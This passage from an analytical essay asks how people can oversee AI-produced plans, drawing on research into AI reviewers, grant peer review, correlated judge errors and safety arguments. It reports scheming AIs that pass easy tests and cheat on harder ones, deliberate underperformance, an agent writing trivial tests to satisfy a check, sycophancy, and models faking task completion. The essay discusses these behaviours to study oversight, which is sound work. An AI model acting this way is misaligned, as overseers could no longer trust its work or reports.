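Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested these checks on cases with known answers. They had an AI model rewrite each of 95 recent papers as four proposals that looked new, then tested the checks with and without the original papers available to consult. A good check should reject all 380 proposals when the originals are available and accept them when they aren't. It should also accept another 400 AI-written ideas used in the test, which weren't in the earlier literature but which later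 papers had at least partly realised.

The table gives results for the four existing checks that were designed to accept or reject a proposal, and for ClaimNov, the researchers' method.

| Check | Copies rejected, out of 380 | Same proposals rejected after removal of the originals | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 52% |
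| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ARC (compares wording only) | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The filter in the first row would have tied for the top score on a test containing only copies, because it rejects nearly everything, including every copy. An overseer who judges an AI reviewer by its record therefore needs to know how the reviewer treats good ideas as well as bad ones.

ClaimNov splits a proposal into its main claims, looks for earlier papers that cover each one, and gives the results to an AI judge. With this method, the judge rejected 1.5 percent of the ideas that were later realised, compared with 11.8 percent when it was given the most similar abstracts instead. ClaimNov also handles partly new work better. When Liu and colleagues added one known contribution to each of 100 new ideas, ClaimNov kept 91 of them, while CoI-Agent kept 76. This supports splitting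 a plan into claims, at least for judging novelty.

Caution is warranted because the same AI model wrote and judged the disguised proposals, each check searched a fixed list of papers rather than the whole literature, and all the papers were about AI. An idea may also turn out to be worthless even if a later paper carries it out.

In Kanke's study, two models searched the literature and judged whether each of the 415 proposed experiments was new. Claude Opus 5.5 found 387 of them distinct from earlier work, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found only 298 distinct. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.27, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That corresponds to agreeing on about 77 percent of the experiments, compared with about 69 percent if each had assigned the same number of each label at random. If two capable models disagree this much about whether an idea has a precedent,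 an overseer shouldn't accept either one's answer without looking at the papers it cites.

### Scoring grant applications

In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six AI models score 2,267 recent British applications in social science, engineering and physical science. They compared the models' rankings with those of the original reviewers, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers. The reviewers' average correlation with each other was only 0.24.

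The model therefore agreed with a human reviewer nearly as well as another human did, but human reviewers agree little with each other. It did much worse against members of the final panels, whose scores had an average correlation of 0.14 with the model's and 0.38 with each other's. Part of that gap may arise because panel members see the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own.

Larger models might do better. Because the applications were confidential, Thelwall and colleagues could use only small and medium-sized models that run offline, and the models saw only two sections of each application. But better models would still leave the problem of what to compare their judgements with, because reviewers often disagree sharply and even a project's result can be a poor test of the original decision. For example, a reasonable idea for a vaccine may fail because of side effects nobody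 could have foreseen.

Thelwall and colleagues think the scores are too weak to replace experts on the final panel. They suggest a model might help find the weakest applications or replace one initial reviewer. The weakness of the scores matters more for unusual applications than for ordinary ones, since a model that predicts average opinion well may still be wrong about a proposal that most reviewers fail to understand.

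### Claims of novelty

AI reviewers may also respond to how applicants describe their work. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, studied 99,245 articles from Britain's national research assessment. They searched the abstracts for 282 phrases that claim novelty, such as "the first attempt", and found at least one in about a sixth of them. ChatGPT gave those articles higher average scores in all four broad subject groups, by 0.08 to 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

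The phrases didn't necessarily cause the higher scores, because researchers who claim novelty may often have done more original work. Experiments that change only the wording are better evidence of a cause, and Kousha and Thelwall summarise several. In one, researchers had AI models rewrite 120 conference submissions to make their claims of novelty more assertive or more cautious. Five AI reviewers generally gave the assertive versions higher scores and the cautious ones lower scores, although the effects varied between models.

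By contrast, ChatGPT showed no preference for novel proposals when it compared pairs from a set of 139 submitted to the Austrian Science Fund. Human decision-makers were more likely to fund the proposals that reviewers had rated as novel. These studies used different models and texts, so they can't establish a general rule, but they raise the possibility that an AI reviewer rewards proposals more reliably for claiming to be new than for being new. If developers trained an AI proposer to win such a reviewer's approval, the training would reward it for claiming novelty whether or not the claim was true.

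### What funders allow

The European Research Council (ERC), a large public funder, forbids its reviewers to delegate evaluation to AI. *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (ERC, March 2026) bars them from using AI to summarise a proposal in place of reading it, judge its methods or decide whether it is novel. They also may not ask AI whether their review has missed an important point. They may use it to look up information on the proposal's topic or to polish their language, subject to rules on confidentiality.

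The council holds people responsible for judging scientific merit, so even a more accurate AI wouldn't satisfy this rule. The rule makes it clear who has to answer for a decision, but it also gives up any help that a well-tested AI reviewer could offer with a plan that confuses the experts.

Other funders use AI to help sort applications. According to Thelwall and colleagues, the funder La Caixa uses language models to find applications that are unlikely to succeed, and people quickly check the models' selections for mistakes. UK Research and Innovation included AI-assisted assessment in its September 2026 reforms, though Salmon notes that it also promised to keep human judgement central.

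That month, a British case showed what can happen without the human check. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that CRANE, a cybersecurity research network that UK Research and Innovation supports, had used AI to reject half the proposals in a funding call before any person read them. Academics objected, and by 5 October CRANE had promised to reassess every application, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

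The backlash doesn't show that the AI chose badly. The second review could help show whether it did, if the new reviewers don't know which proposals the AI rejected. Funders could routinely collect such evidence by sending a random sample of AI rejections to human reviewers. If people would reverse 5 percent of the rejections, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. This would measure whether people agree with the AI, not whether it is correct, but it would at least reveal mistakes that both the funder and its experts would recognise.

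### Behaviour where nobody checks

An AI's honesty, like its skill, might not carry over. Carlsmith gives the example of a manager who reviews an employee's code. The review may be thorough enough to catch innocent mistakes but not bugs the employee has deliberately hidden. It can still be enough if the manager also has good reason to think the employee isn't hiding bugs.

With a human colleague, that reason may come from years of working together, but it is harder to get for an AI. The most serious possibility is scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals and behaves well in tests so that people will trust it later. Carlsmith warns that a schemer can defeat the test with physics problems by answering honestly at levels 1 and 2 and cheating at level 3. It could also do deliberately poor work to hide its capabilities. In either case its record would be accurate, but people would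 draw the wrong conclusion from it.

A milder version of this problem can arise without a secret goal. Training on checkable tasks rewards an AI for passing the check, so it can learn to do good work only because good work passes. The agent that wrote ten trivial tests for its own program had learned how to satisfy a faulty check. When the only check is human opinion, the same tendency may become sycophancy, with the AI giving reviewers what they are inclined to like.

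Hidden checks help with both problems. If an AI can't tell which tasks people will inspect, it has to behave well on all of them to avoid being caught. But this works only if people can recognise bad work when they inspect it. A plan to protect several hundred thousand people may also look different enough from a test for the AI to tell them apart.

Another option is to look inside the system. Carlsmith points out that if tools could show what an AI was trying to do, people would have strong evidence about its work even where they couldn't judge the work itself. Weaker tools would still help if they could rule out some kinds of deception, although a sufficiently capable AI might be able to manipulate what they show. Developers might also train systems on crisp tasks until their general ability carries over to fuzzy ones, but he notes that this may require much more powerful systems, which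 would be at greater risk of scheming.

### Testing a reviewer for the flood defence

The council could ask for a separate AI reviewer and test it on work as similar to the plan as possible. Engineers would take marine designs whose results they know, insert flaws into some of them, and count how many the reviewer finds. Suppose it finds 80 percent of the flaws, never reports one that isn't there, and then finds nothing wrong with the flood defence. If the council had thought the plan 20 percent likely to be good, it should now think it 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), or 56 percent, likely.

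Four such reviewers would raise it above 99 percent if their mistakes were independent, but they probably wouldn't be. Kanke found that a model's rankings agreed more with those of models from the same company than with those of models from elsewhere, so the council should at least choose reviewers from different companies. Even those reviewers may make the same mistakes if they learned from the same engineering textbooks.

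The engineers can also plant only the flaws they know about. If a reviewer is good at finding weak steel and jammed joints, they have reason to trust it on those flaws. Its record is much weaker evidence that it would notice a wave pattern that appears only when all thirty structures are in place and that neither the engineers nor anyone who wrote its training data has ever seen.

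## The case that review will fail without anyone noticing

If every reviewer misses that wave pattern, the review will look the same to the council as it would for a sound design. The experts will be satisfied, the AI reviewers will report no flaws and the pilot will pass. Some researchers expect such failures once AI systems do most of the work on questions that people judge badly. An overseer could then use every available safeguard and still approve a disastrous plan with great confidence.

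Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make this case about AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers hope to hand more and more of this research to AI systems, with each generation helping to check the next.

### How honest researchers could reach a false conclusion

The research would end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system isn't scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the developer releases the new system, which then helps to assess its own successor. A wrong assessment can therefore let an untrustworthy system help with the next assessment.

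A scheming AI could sabotage this research, or everyone could fail to find a solution and know it. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside. They assume that the AI researchers have no hidden goals, and argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong:

1. The assessment has to be accurate as well as reassuring. Among systems given a 1 percent risk of scheming, about one in a hundred should turn out to be schemers.
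2. Nobody can safely measure the thing that matters. Researchers can't put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. They have to study substitutes, such as its answers on an honesty test, judge what those imply, and then combine many such results.
3. Human judgement on these tasks is systematically flawed. An AI that learns from human feedback will make mistakes that human reviewers also tend to miss.
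4. Trial and error can't be relied on to expose the mistakes, because releasing a dangerous system could be catastrophic.
5. The AI researchers therefore have to make these judgements well the first time, and nobody yet has a training method that ensures they will.

The assessment can be wrong even if every study's uncertainty is estimated correctly, because the team may misjudge how those uncertainties are connected. The assumption that the AI is "honest" is also modest, because an AI with no hidden objective qualifies even if it sometimes cheats on a test.

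### Why AI errors may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research also contains errors, but they give five reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to catch.

Review could fail unnoticed partly because training optimises the work for approval, which removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose an AI's early work contains 100 errors, reviewers can spot 90 of them, and training eliminates those 90. The work is now far better, but reviewers who used to catch 90 percent of the errors now catch none, so a clean review is no longer evidence about the ten that remain.

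AI systems may also make mistakes that people don't expect. An AI doing research might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which reveals its purpose to the system being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not look for it. But if an AI and its human reviewers have different blind spots, each can also catch errors that the other would miss.

Copies of an AI share their training, so they may make the same mistakes. Reviewers will also miss more when they are under pressure to get through a large volume of work. More studies mean more possible connections to consider, since ten studies make 45 pairs and a thousand make almost 500,000. An AI's argument may also depend on concepts that people don't have, or on patterns it has found in more data than anyone could read.

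AI systems can produce misleading work when they can't do what they are asked. When researchers set impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29 percent of samples that it had finished. Newer models have since replaced both. But researchers could count these cases only because they caught them, so the figures are weak evidence that people will miss such work.

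### When trial and error is too dangerous

Scientists often misjudge ideas, but science has generally progressed because other researchers build on those ideas and discover that they don't work. Bowkis and colleagues think this correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology, where they are hard to verify. In alignment, the decisive test is to release the system, so the first clear sign of a wrong assessment might be the disaster the assessment was supposed to prevent.

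Christiano accepts part of this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 reply to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt. But he thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before then by studying toy versions of the problem. He worries that nothing forces them to solve alignment in time, because companies can probably build valuable products without solving it. He expects people to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the biggest questions.

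This part of the pessimists' case therefore matters much more for a plan like the flood defence than for a funder's harmless experiments.

### Ten studies and one assumption

Suppose ten studies all find a system safe, and each has a 0.3 probability of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten are wrong is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006. Now suppose all ten rest on one assumption, which has a 0.1 probability of being false, and every study is wrong if that assumption is false. The probability that all ten are wrong is then at least 0.1, about 17,000 times higher.

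Checking the studies one at a time might not reveal this. If each study also has a 0.22 probability of being wrong when the assumption is true, its overall probability of being wrong is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22, which is still about 0.3. Adding ten more studies with the same assumption would hardly help, because the probability that all the studies are wrong would stay at about 0.1. Testing the assumption until it had a 0.01 probability of being false would cut that figure tenfold.

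An overseer can do this only if someone has noticed the assumption. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some connections are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are unknown or appear suddenly. If a new AI learns to interfere with its own training, for example, every study that assumed it couldn't may fail at once. Debate and other ways of splitting up a question don't yet solve this, because they lack a satisfactory way to recombine uncertain answers whose errors are connected.

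Researchers have measured shared errors among AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models judged the same 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one. A standard formula turns the average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent judges:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

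With *k* = 9 judges and φ = 0.39, *n* is about 2.2. Adding more judges could never raise *n* above 1/0.39, or about 2.6, if the average correlation stayed the same. If the council's four AI reviewers were this alike, they would count for fewer than two independent reviewers. Even two independent reviewers would raise the council's confidence in the flood defence only from 20 to 86 percent, and it needs 99 percent.

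Choosing varied reviewers helps, but not enough. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their random training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Ignoring these correlations can change a conclusion. In one example, treating all 1,000 votes as independent gave a statistically significant result, but treating each of the 100 pairs under comparison as one observation did not.

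Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, while picking at random among the wrong answers would have produced a match 33 percent of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that people may rely more on AI oversight just as its failures become more alike. The comparison with random picking makes the overlap look more striking than it is, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models.

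Shared errors can also cause false rejections. Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge that graded against its own answers overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. It marked a wrong answer as correct when it had made the same mistake, and couldn't give credit for a correct answer to a question it had got wrong. A panel of similar AI reviewers could unanimously reject a good plan because the plan's designer knew something they didn't.

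### When the argument is likelier to fail than the plan

A single argument can mislead an overseer too, if it concludes that a risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that its own argument is sound. Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens and *A* that the argument is sound. The probability the overseer needs is

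P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

Suppose the risk of catastrophe stated in a report is one in a million. The overseer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 percent risk of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. If the stated risk were one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

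A 1 percent chance of a flaw isn't unusually pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in the top journals. Many errors never lead to a retraction, and error rates may differ between fields. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them.

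One of their examples is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. Some people feared that it could produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. An analysis central to the collider's safety report put the risk below two in a billion per year, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument was 0.3 percent, more than a million times the stated risk.

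The argument did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the survival of the Earth and stars through similar natural collisions. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody could have observed anything else, because observers exist only where their planet has survived. They corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. So experts had missed a flaw in a very important argument, but its conclusion apparently still held. The case also shows that people can correct a safety argument without waiting for a disaster, though here they did so only after the collider had been running for five years.

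Ord and colleagues' main test case is the Large Hadron Collider, which critics feared might create black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument about new physics can justify that much confidence, because the chance that the argument contains a mistake is far greater.

Ord and colleagues viewed the structure of the published safety analysis more favourably, because it had three layers of defence. Theory predicts that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, in which case natural ones would have been just as dangerous to the Earth, which has survived. If that was wrong too, either black holes would grow too slowly to matter, or natural ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Three independent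 layers that each had a 1 percent chance of failing would all fail only one time in a million. Ord and colleagues also recommended that separate groups repeat the calculations, and that a "red team" try to show that the plan is dangerous.

When an argument puts a risk close to zero, doubts about the argument can raise the estimate much more than lower it, because it has almost no room to fall. The harder problem is estimating the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, because few people have any idea what figure to use. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues set an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths and assumed a one in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed. The project would then be acceptable only if the chance of it destroying the Earth, if the argument was flawed, was below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure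 without further argument, but they had no way to show that the true figure was higher.

### Failures that nobody thought of

Reviewers often approve a plan by listing the ways it could fail, ruling each one out and concluding that it will work. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, expected a yield of four to eight megatons. The bomb produced 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout led to the death of a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the relevant physics, and the stakes were obvious, but they hadn't thought of that reaction.

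The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that this kind of oversight is normal in science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* sets out his problem of unconceived alternatives. When Aristotle's account of motion was dominant, the evidence also supported the later theories of Descartes and Newton, but nobody had thought of them. The same was true when each of those theories was dominant. Stanford infers that today's best theories probably also have serious alternatives that nobody has conceived.

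Critics reply that science has changed. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber suggest that large, well-connected scientific communities may find alternatives that individuals miss. Stanford (2015) answers in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* that professional careers, peer-reviewed grants and very large projects have made scientists less free to pursue unorthodox ideas. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* reports another objection, that history doesn't provide evidence of plausible unconceived alternatives in particular fields. Philip Kitcher asks sceptics to produce a rival before he gives up a theory.

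Kitcher's demand is reasonable for someone deciding what to believe, but less so for a council, because the city may flood before anyone produces a rival theory. Still, an unconceived theory endangers a plan only if it predicts something different for that plan. Engineers can build bridges safely with Newton's mechanics even though physicists have replaced it. For the flood defence, the greater danger is probably a consequence of familiar physics that nobody has worked out, as at Castle Bravo. Unless it shares the designer's blind spots, an AI reviewer could help here because it can search for failures much faster than people can.

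### Can anyone check a decisive plan?

In *AGI Ruin*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim about what he calls pivotal acts, actions drastic enough to save the world from dangerous AI. He claims that no plan for such an act from a highly capable AI is both checkable by people and safe to use only after they have checked it.

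He argues that a plan people couldn't have made themselves must exploit facts they don't know, so they can't use their own knowledge to work out everything it will do. If they can predict all its effects, he says, the AI must be much weaker than they are in the plan's field. He compares the overseer to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the design of an air conditioner but can't tell why the air comes out cold, because the design uses physics that nobody yet knows.

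Christiano calls the claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his experience, checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. He also rejects the search for a single pivotal act, because he thinks AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advances in alignment research or convincing demonstrations of the risks.

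Yudkowsky infers too quickly that people who don't know a fact can't confirm it. The AI could explain the physics of the air conditioner and suggest experiments that a thirteenth-century reader could carry out. People can't predict every effect of ordinary plans either, including plans for sea walls. They need enough evidence to rule out the unacceptable effects. But Christiano's reply depends on experience with products that people can usually test and with makers who haven't learned what their reviewers overlook. It is weaker when the plan allows only one attempt and training has rewarded the AI for winning approval.

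### Do human-made plans have the same problem?

People designed Castle Bravo, wrote the collider's safety report and believed in the aether, so an argument for refusing every AI plan because of undetected errors would also justify refusing many human ones. The pessimists' case depends on AI work being more prone to undetected errors than human work, and the evidence for that is incomplete.

Human researchers also write for approval, because their careers depend on it, but training can apply the same pressure to an AI far more often and more consistently. People also share textbooks and assumptions, but Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Wenger and Kenett in which different AI models' answers to creative tasks were much more similar to each other than people's answers were. This supports the claim that AI work is more correlated than human work, though the experiment didn't test safety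 assessments.

For the council, whether the plan has precedents may matter more than who wrote it. Suppose the arguments for the sea wall and the flood defence each have 30 steps, and each step has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious error. Each argument has about a 3 percent chance of containing one. Even with an error, the wall would probably hold, because similar walls have held despite their designers' mistakes. If an error gave it a 2 percent chance of failing, the possibility of error would add only 0.06 percentage points to the risk. The flood defence's structures have no such record. If an error gave them a 50 percent chance of failing, it would add 1.5 points, which is more than the 1 percent or so that the council can accept. The calculation would be the same if a human engineer had designed them.

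## Do expert reviewers mark down new ideas?

Reviewers can overlook good ideas as well as fatal flaws. If they undervalue new ideas, the foresight rule will block many good plans.

The harm from a bias against new ideas depends on how sure the overseer has to be. The funder with a 5 percent threshold risks $1 million for a net gain of $20 million. Suppose an idea has an 8 percent chance of success, but reviewers are put off by its strangeness and estimate only 4 percent. The funder refuses it and gives up an average gain of $680,000 (0.08 × 20 − 0.92 × 1, in millions). The council's threshold is 99 percent, which an untried flood defence would probably miss even with perfectly fair reviewers. The bias would therefore do most of its damage in research funding, which is also where most of the evidence comes from.

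### A grant competition at a medical school

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment run within a real grant competition at a US medical school. The school asked for research ideas on endocrine disease, which affects the body's hormones, and received 150 proposals, each by a single author and about six pages long. The 12 best won $2,500 each and formed the basis for a second round worth $1 million.

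The researchers recruited 142 accomplished medical scientists from the school and gave each of them 15 proposals chosen at random. That produced 2,130 scores, or about 14 for each proposal. The reviewers didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was reviewing it. They rated each proposal's likely impact on patients, care or research from 1 to 10.

To measure novelty, the researchers had a librarian describe each proposal with terms from the standard vocabulary for indexing medical papers. The average proposal received about 12 terms, which make 66 pairs. The researchers then calculated the share of each proposal's pairs that appeared in none of the 21 million articles in the PubMed database, and ranked the proposals by that share.

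Highly novel proposals received lower scores. The researchers estimate that moving from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by 2.67 points, but they fitted a straight line to a curved relationship. Among the less novel proposals, scores rose slightly with novelty. Reviewers penalized the most novel fifth, which would include an unprecedented plan.

Reviewers were also harsher on work close to their own. Those who had never published on endocrine disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had. A finer measure compared the subject terms of each proposal with those of the reviewer's papers, and the most distant reviewers gave scores about one point higher than the closest. Reviewers were assigned at random, so this is good evidence that closeness to the work lowered the scores. If the school had used only the closest expert for each proposal, the average proposal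 would have moved about 32 places in the ranking. An overseer's choice of experts can therefore matter a great deal, even when all are competent.

### How firm the penalty is

The researchers could assign reviewers at random, but they couldn't randomize how novel each proposal was. People who propose highly novel work may differ from those who don't, so the researchers adjusted for each applicant's publications and citations, the topic, and features of the proposal such as its length. They had this information only for some of the school's own applicants, which left 689 scores. At about 14 scores per proposal, that is only about 49 proposals.

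Without the adjustments, the estimated penalty was 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Boudreau and colleagues reply that extra adjustments generally made the penalty larger, and that their adjustments explained the scores almost as well as treating every proposal separately would. This defence is reasonable, but the penalty appears only after adjustment, in about 49 proposals, so it needs support from other studies.

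An earlier version of the work, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), described the penalty as uniform and estimated that one standard deviation more novelty lowered a proposal's ranking by 4.5 percentile points. The 2016 version reports a penalty only for the most novel proposals.

Boudreau and colleagues also accept that highly novel work may be worse on average, in which case the low scores would be accurate. Nobody has measured the proposals' actual quality.

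### Grants in Switzerland and the United States

In *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (2021), Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin examined 255 applications to Sinergia, a Swiss programme for teams seeking breakthroughs. They measured the novelty of the applicants rather than the proposals. A scientist counted as novel if, in the previous three years, they had published a paper citing a combination of journals that nobody had cited together before, and at least 20 later papers had used the same combination.

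A novel scientist led about 35 of the applications. The reported figures imply that the programme funded roughly 29 percent of these and 47 percent of the others. After adjustment for the team's record and the type of project, applications led by a novel scientist scored 0.70 points lower on a scale from 1 to 6. Having a few novel scientists on the team did no measurable harm to an application, but having a large share of them did. Novel scientists were still more likely than others to apply.

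This fits the medical school's result, but the evidence is indirect, because a scientist with one unusual paper may propose a routine project. Also, 35 applications is a small sample.

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, had far more data. They studied 103,164 funding periods of standard NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2015, and asked which ones the agency renewed. About 45 percent won renewal. The researchers measured the riskiness of the work from the papers it had produced, in four ways, and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth:

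| Measure of risk | Gap in renewal rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Difference between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 |
| Disruption: later papers cite the work but not the sources it drew on | 11.1 |
| Distance from the scientist's own earlier research | 6.9 |
| Distance from what other grant holders in the area study | 4.0 |

In every case the NIH renewed the riskier grants less often, but it renewed the more novel grants more often. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty by the share of subject-term pairs that had first appeared in the literature within the previous three years. Novelty raised the chance of renewal about as much as risk lowered it.

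An idea can be new and still easy to test. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, which contradicted decades of medical opinion. But the test was simple. They found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some and developed gastritis.

A penalty for risk may be sensible, since risky projects fail more often. Azoulay and Greenblatt give two reasons to think this penalty is too large. On two of their four measures, it was larger for more novel research, where reviewers know least about what success might bring. Among renewed grants, patents also cited papers from the riskier grants more often, which suggests that risky work had to meet a higher standard to be renewed.

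The patent evidence is weaker than it looks. It compares averages across renewed grants, and a few very large successes can raise the average for risky work even if the projects that just missed renewal would have achieved little. On one of the four measures, adjusting for earlier productivity also reversed the result. More generally, these findings are correlations, and the measures of risk may partly reflect poor results, because a grant with a wide gap in citations between its best and worst papers has produced at least one paper that hardly anyone cited.

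### How doubts outweigh strengths

A controlled experiment can separate risk from poor results. In *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling asked 605 experienced reviewers to score two short summaries of imaginary grant applications. One summary had no weaknesses. The other came in three versions, with a risky method, an inexperienced lead scientist, or both. All three versions made the same claims about innovation and importance.

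Most reviewers gave the risky application a worse score, which was right because it was weaker. But their marks for innovation and importance also affected the overall score less when the application was risky.

Gallo and Schmaling suggest that the summaries made the dangers easier to picture than the benefits. The summaries included a specific risk, that toxic side effects in the first stage would stop the rest of the project, but described the benefits only as high potential. If that explanation is right, someone proposing a strange plan should describe its benefits as concretely as critics can describe its failures, though an AI trained to win approval could do the same for a bad plan. The sample may also be unusual, because fewer than 8 percent of those invited took part.

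Reviewers also influence each other. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in two grant competitions with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, reviewers saw invented scores attributed to other experts. Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45.

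In the second competition, reviewers explained their decisions. Those who saw scores lower than their own were more likely to discuss the proposal itself, usually its weaknesses. One reviewer gave a microbiome study a 5, saw scores from 1 to 3, and lowered their own score to 3 because the applicants hadn't said how they would control for another influence on gut bacteria. Reviewers who saw similar or higher scores were more likely to write that they trusted their own judgement.

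The effect on a proposal's average score is small. Suppose one reviewer gives it 8 and another gives it 2. If they see each other's scores and revise by the average amounts, they end at 7.24 and 2.45, and the mean falls from 5 to about 4.85. Part of this drop may arise because a reviewer who starts near the top has more room to go down than up. When Lane and colleagues looked only at middling scores, which could move either way, the average drop was 0.63 and the average rise was 0.56. The gap widened again, to a drop of 0.91 and a rise of 0.51, when they compared each reviewer's responses across several of those proposals.

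Sharing scores also hides disagreement. In the example, the gap between the reviewers shrinks from 6 points to 4.8, so a funder that wanted to give extra credit to divisive projects would find them harder to identify. Such a funder would do better to collect independent scores before any discussion.

### Novel papers do better than novel proposals

The strongest contrary evidence comes from journals. In *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022), Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues obtained the records of 20,538 papers submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submitted to 47 physical science journals. Unlike most researchers in this field, they could see rejected papers as well as accepted ones. They counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that other papers rarely cite together.

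Journals accepted 32 percent of papers on average, and they accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Editors were more likely to send novel papers out for review, and they favoured novel papers over others that reviewers liked equally. Reviewers were roughly neutral overall, though those for the physical science journals slightly preferred novel work.

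Familiarity helped even more. Teplitskiy and colleagues also measured how conventional the bulk of a paper's references were. Across all the journals, the most conventional fifth of papers did 19.9 points better than the least conventional fifth, though *Cell* was an exception. A paper can score highly on both measures by adding one unusual combination to a mostly familiar base, which a plan that is strange throughout would lack.

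Wang and Veugelers report in *Bias against Novelty in Science* that novel papers typically appear in journals with lower impact factors than one would expect, meaning that other papers cite those journals less often. But a list of published papers doesn't show whether higher-impact journals rejected the novel papers or never received them. The submission records are therefore better evidence of what editors and reviewers do, at least at these 49 journals.

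Journals and grant panels may treat new ideas differently because a paper submitted to a journal already includes results. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a theory by Gross and Bergstrom that sceptical evaluators can favour novel ideas when researchers have results to persuade them. NIH renewals also fit this theory, since the applicants have several years of funded work to show.

| Study | What the reviewers judged | What counted as novel | Effect of high novelty |
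|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Short proposals | New pairs of subject terms | Lower scores |
| Ayoubi and colleagues | Proposals and applicants | Applicants' new combinations of cited journals | Lower scores, less funding |
| Azoulay and Greenblatt | Renewals of funded work | Recent pairs of subject terms | More renewals |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Finished papers | Rare combinations of cited journals | More acceptances |

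Four studies with different measures can't prove that results make the difference. Scientists may also abandon their weakest novel ideas before writing them up, so the ones that reach journals would be better. Still, results are the most plausible explanation, which strengthens the case for small trials. Reviewers seem most likely to mark down an AI plan when it exists only on paper, and a pilot would give them results to judge as well as the idea.

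### Famous rejections and the missing count

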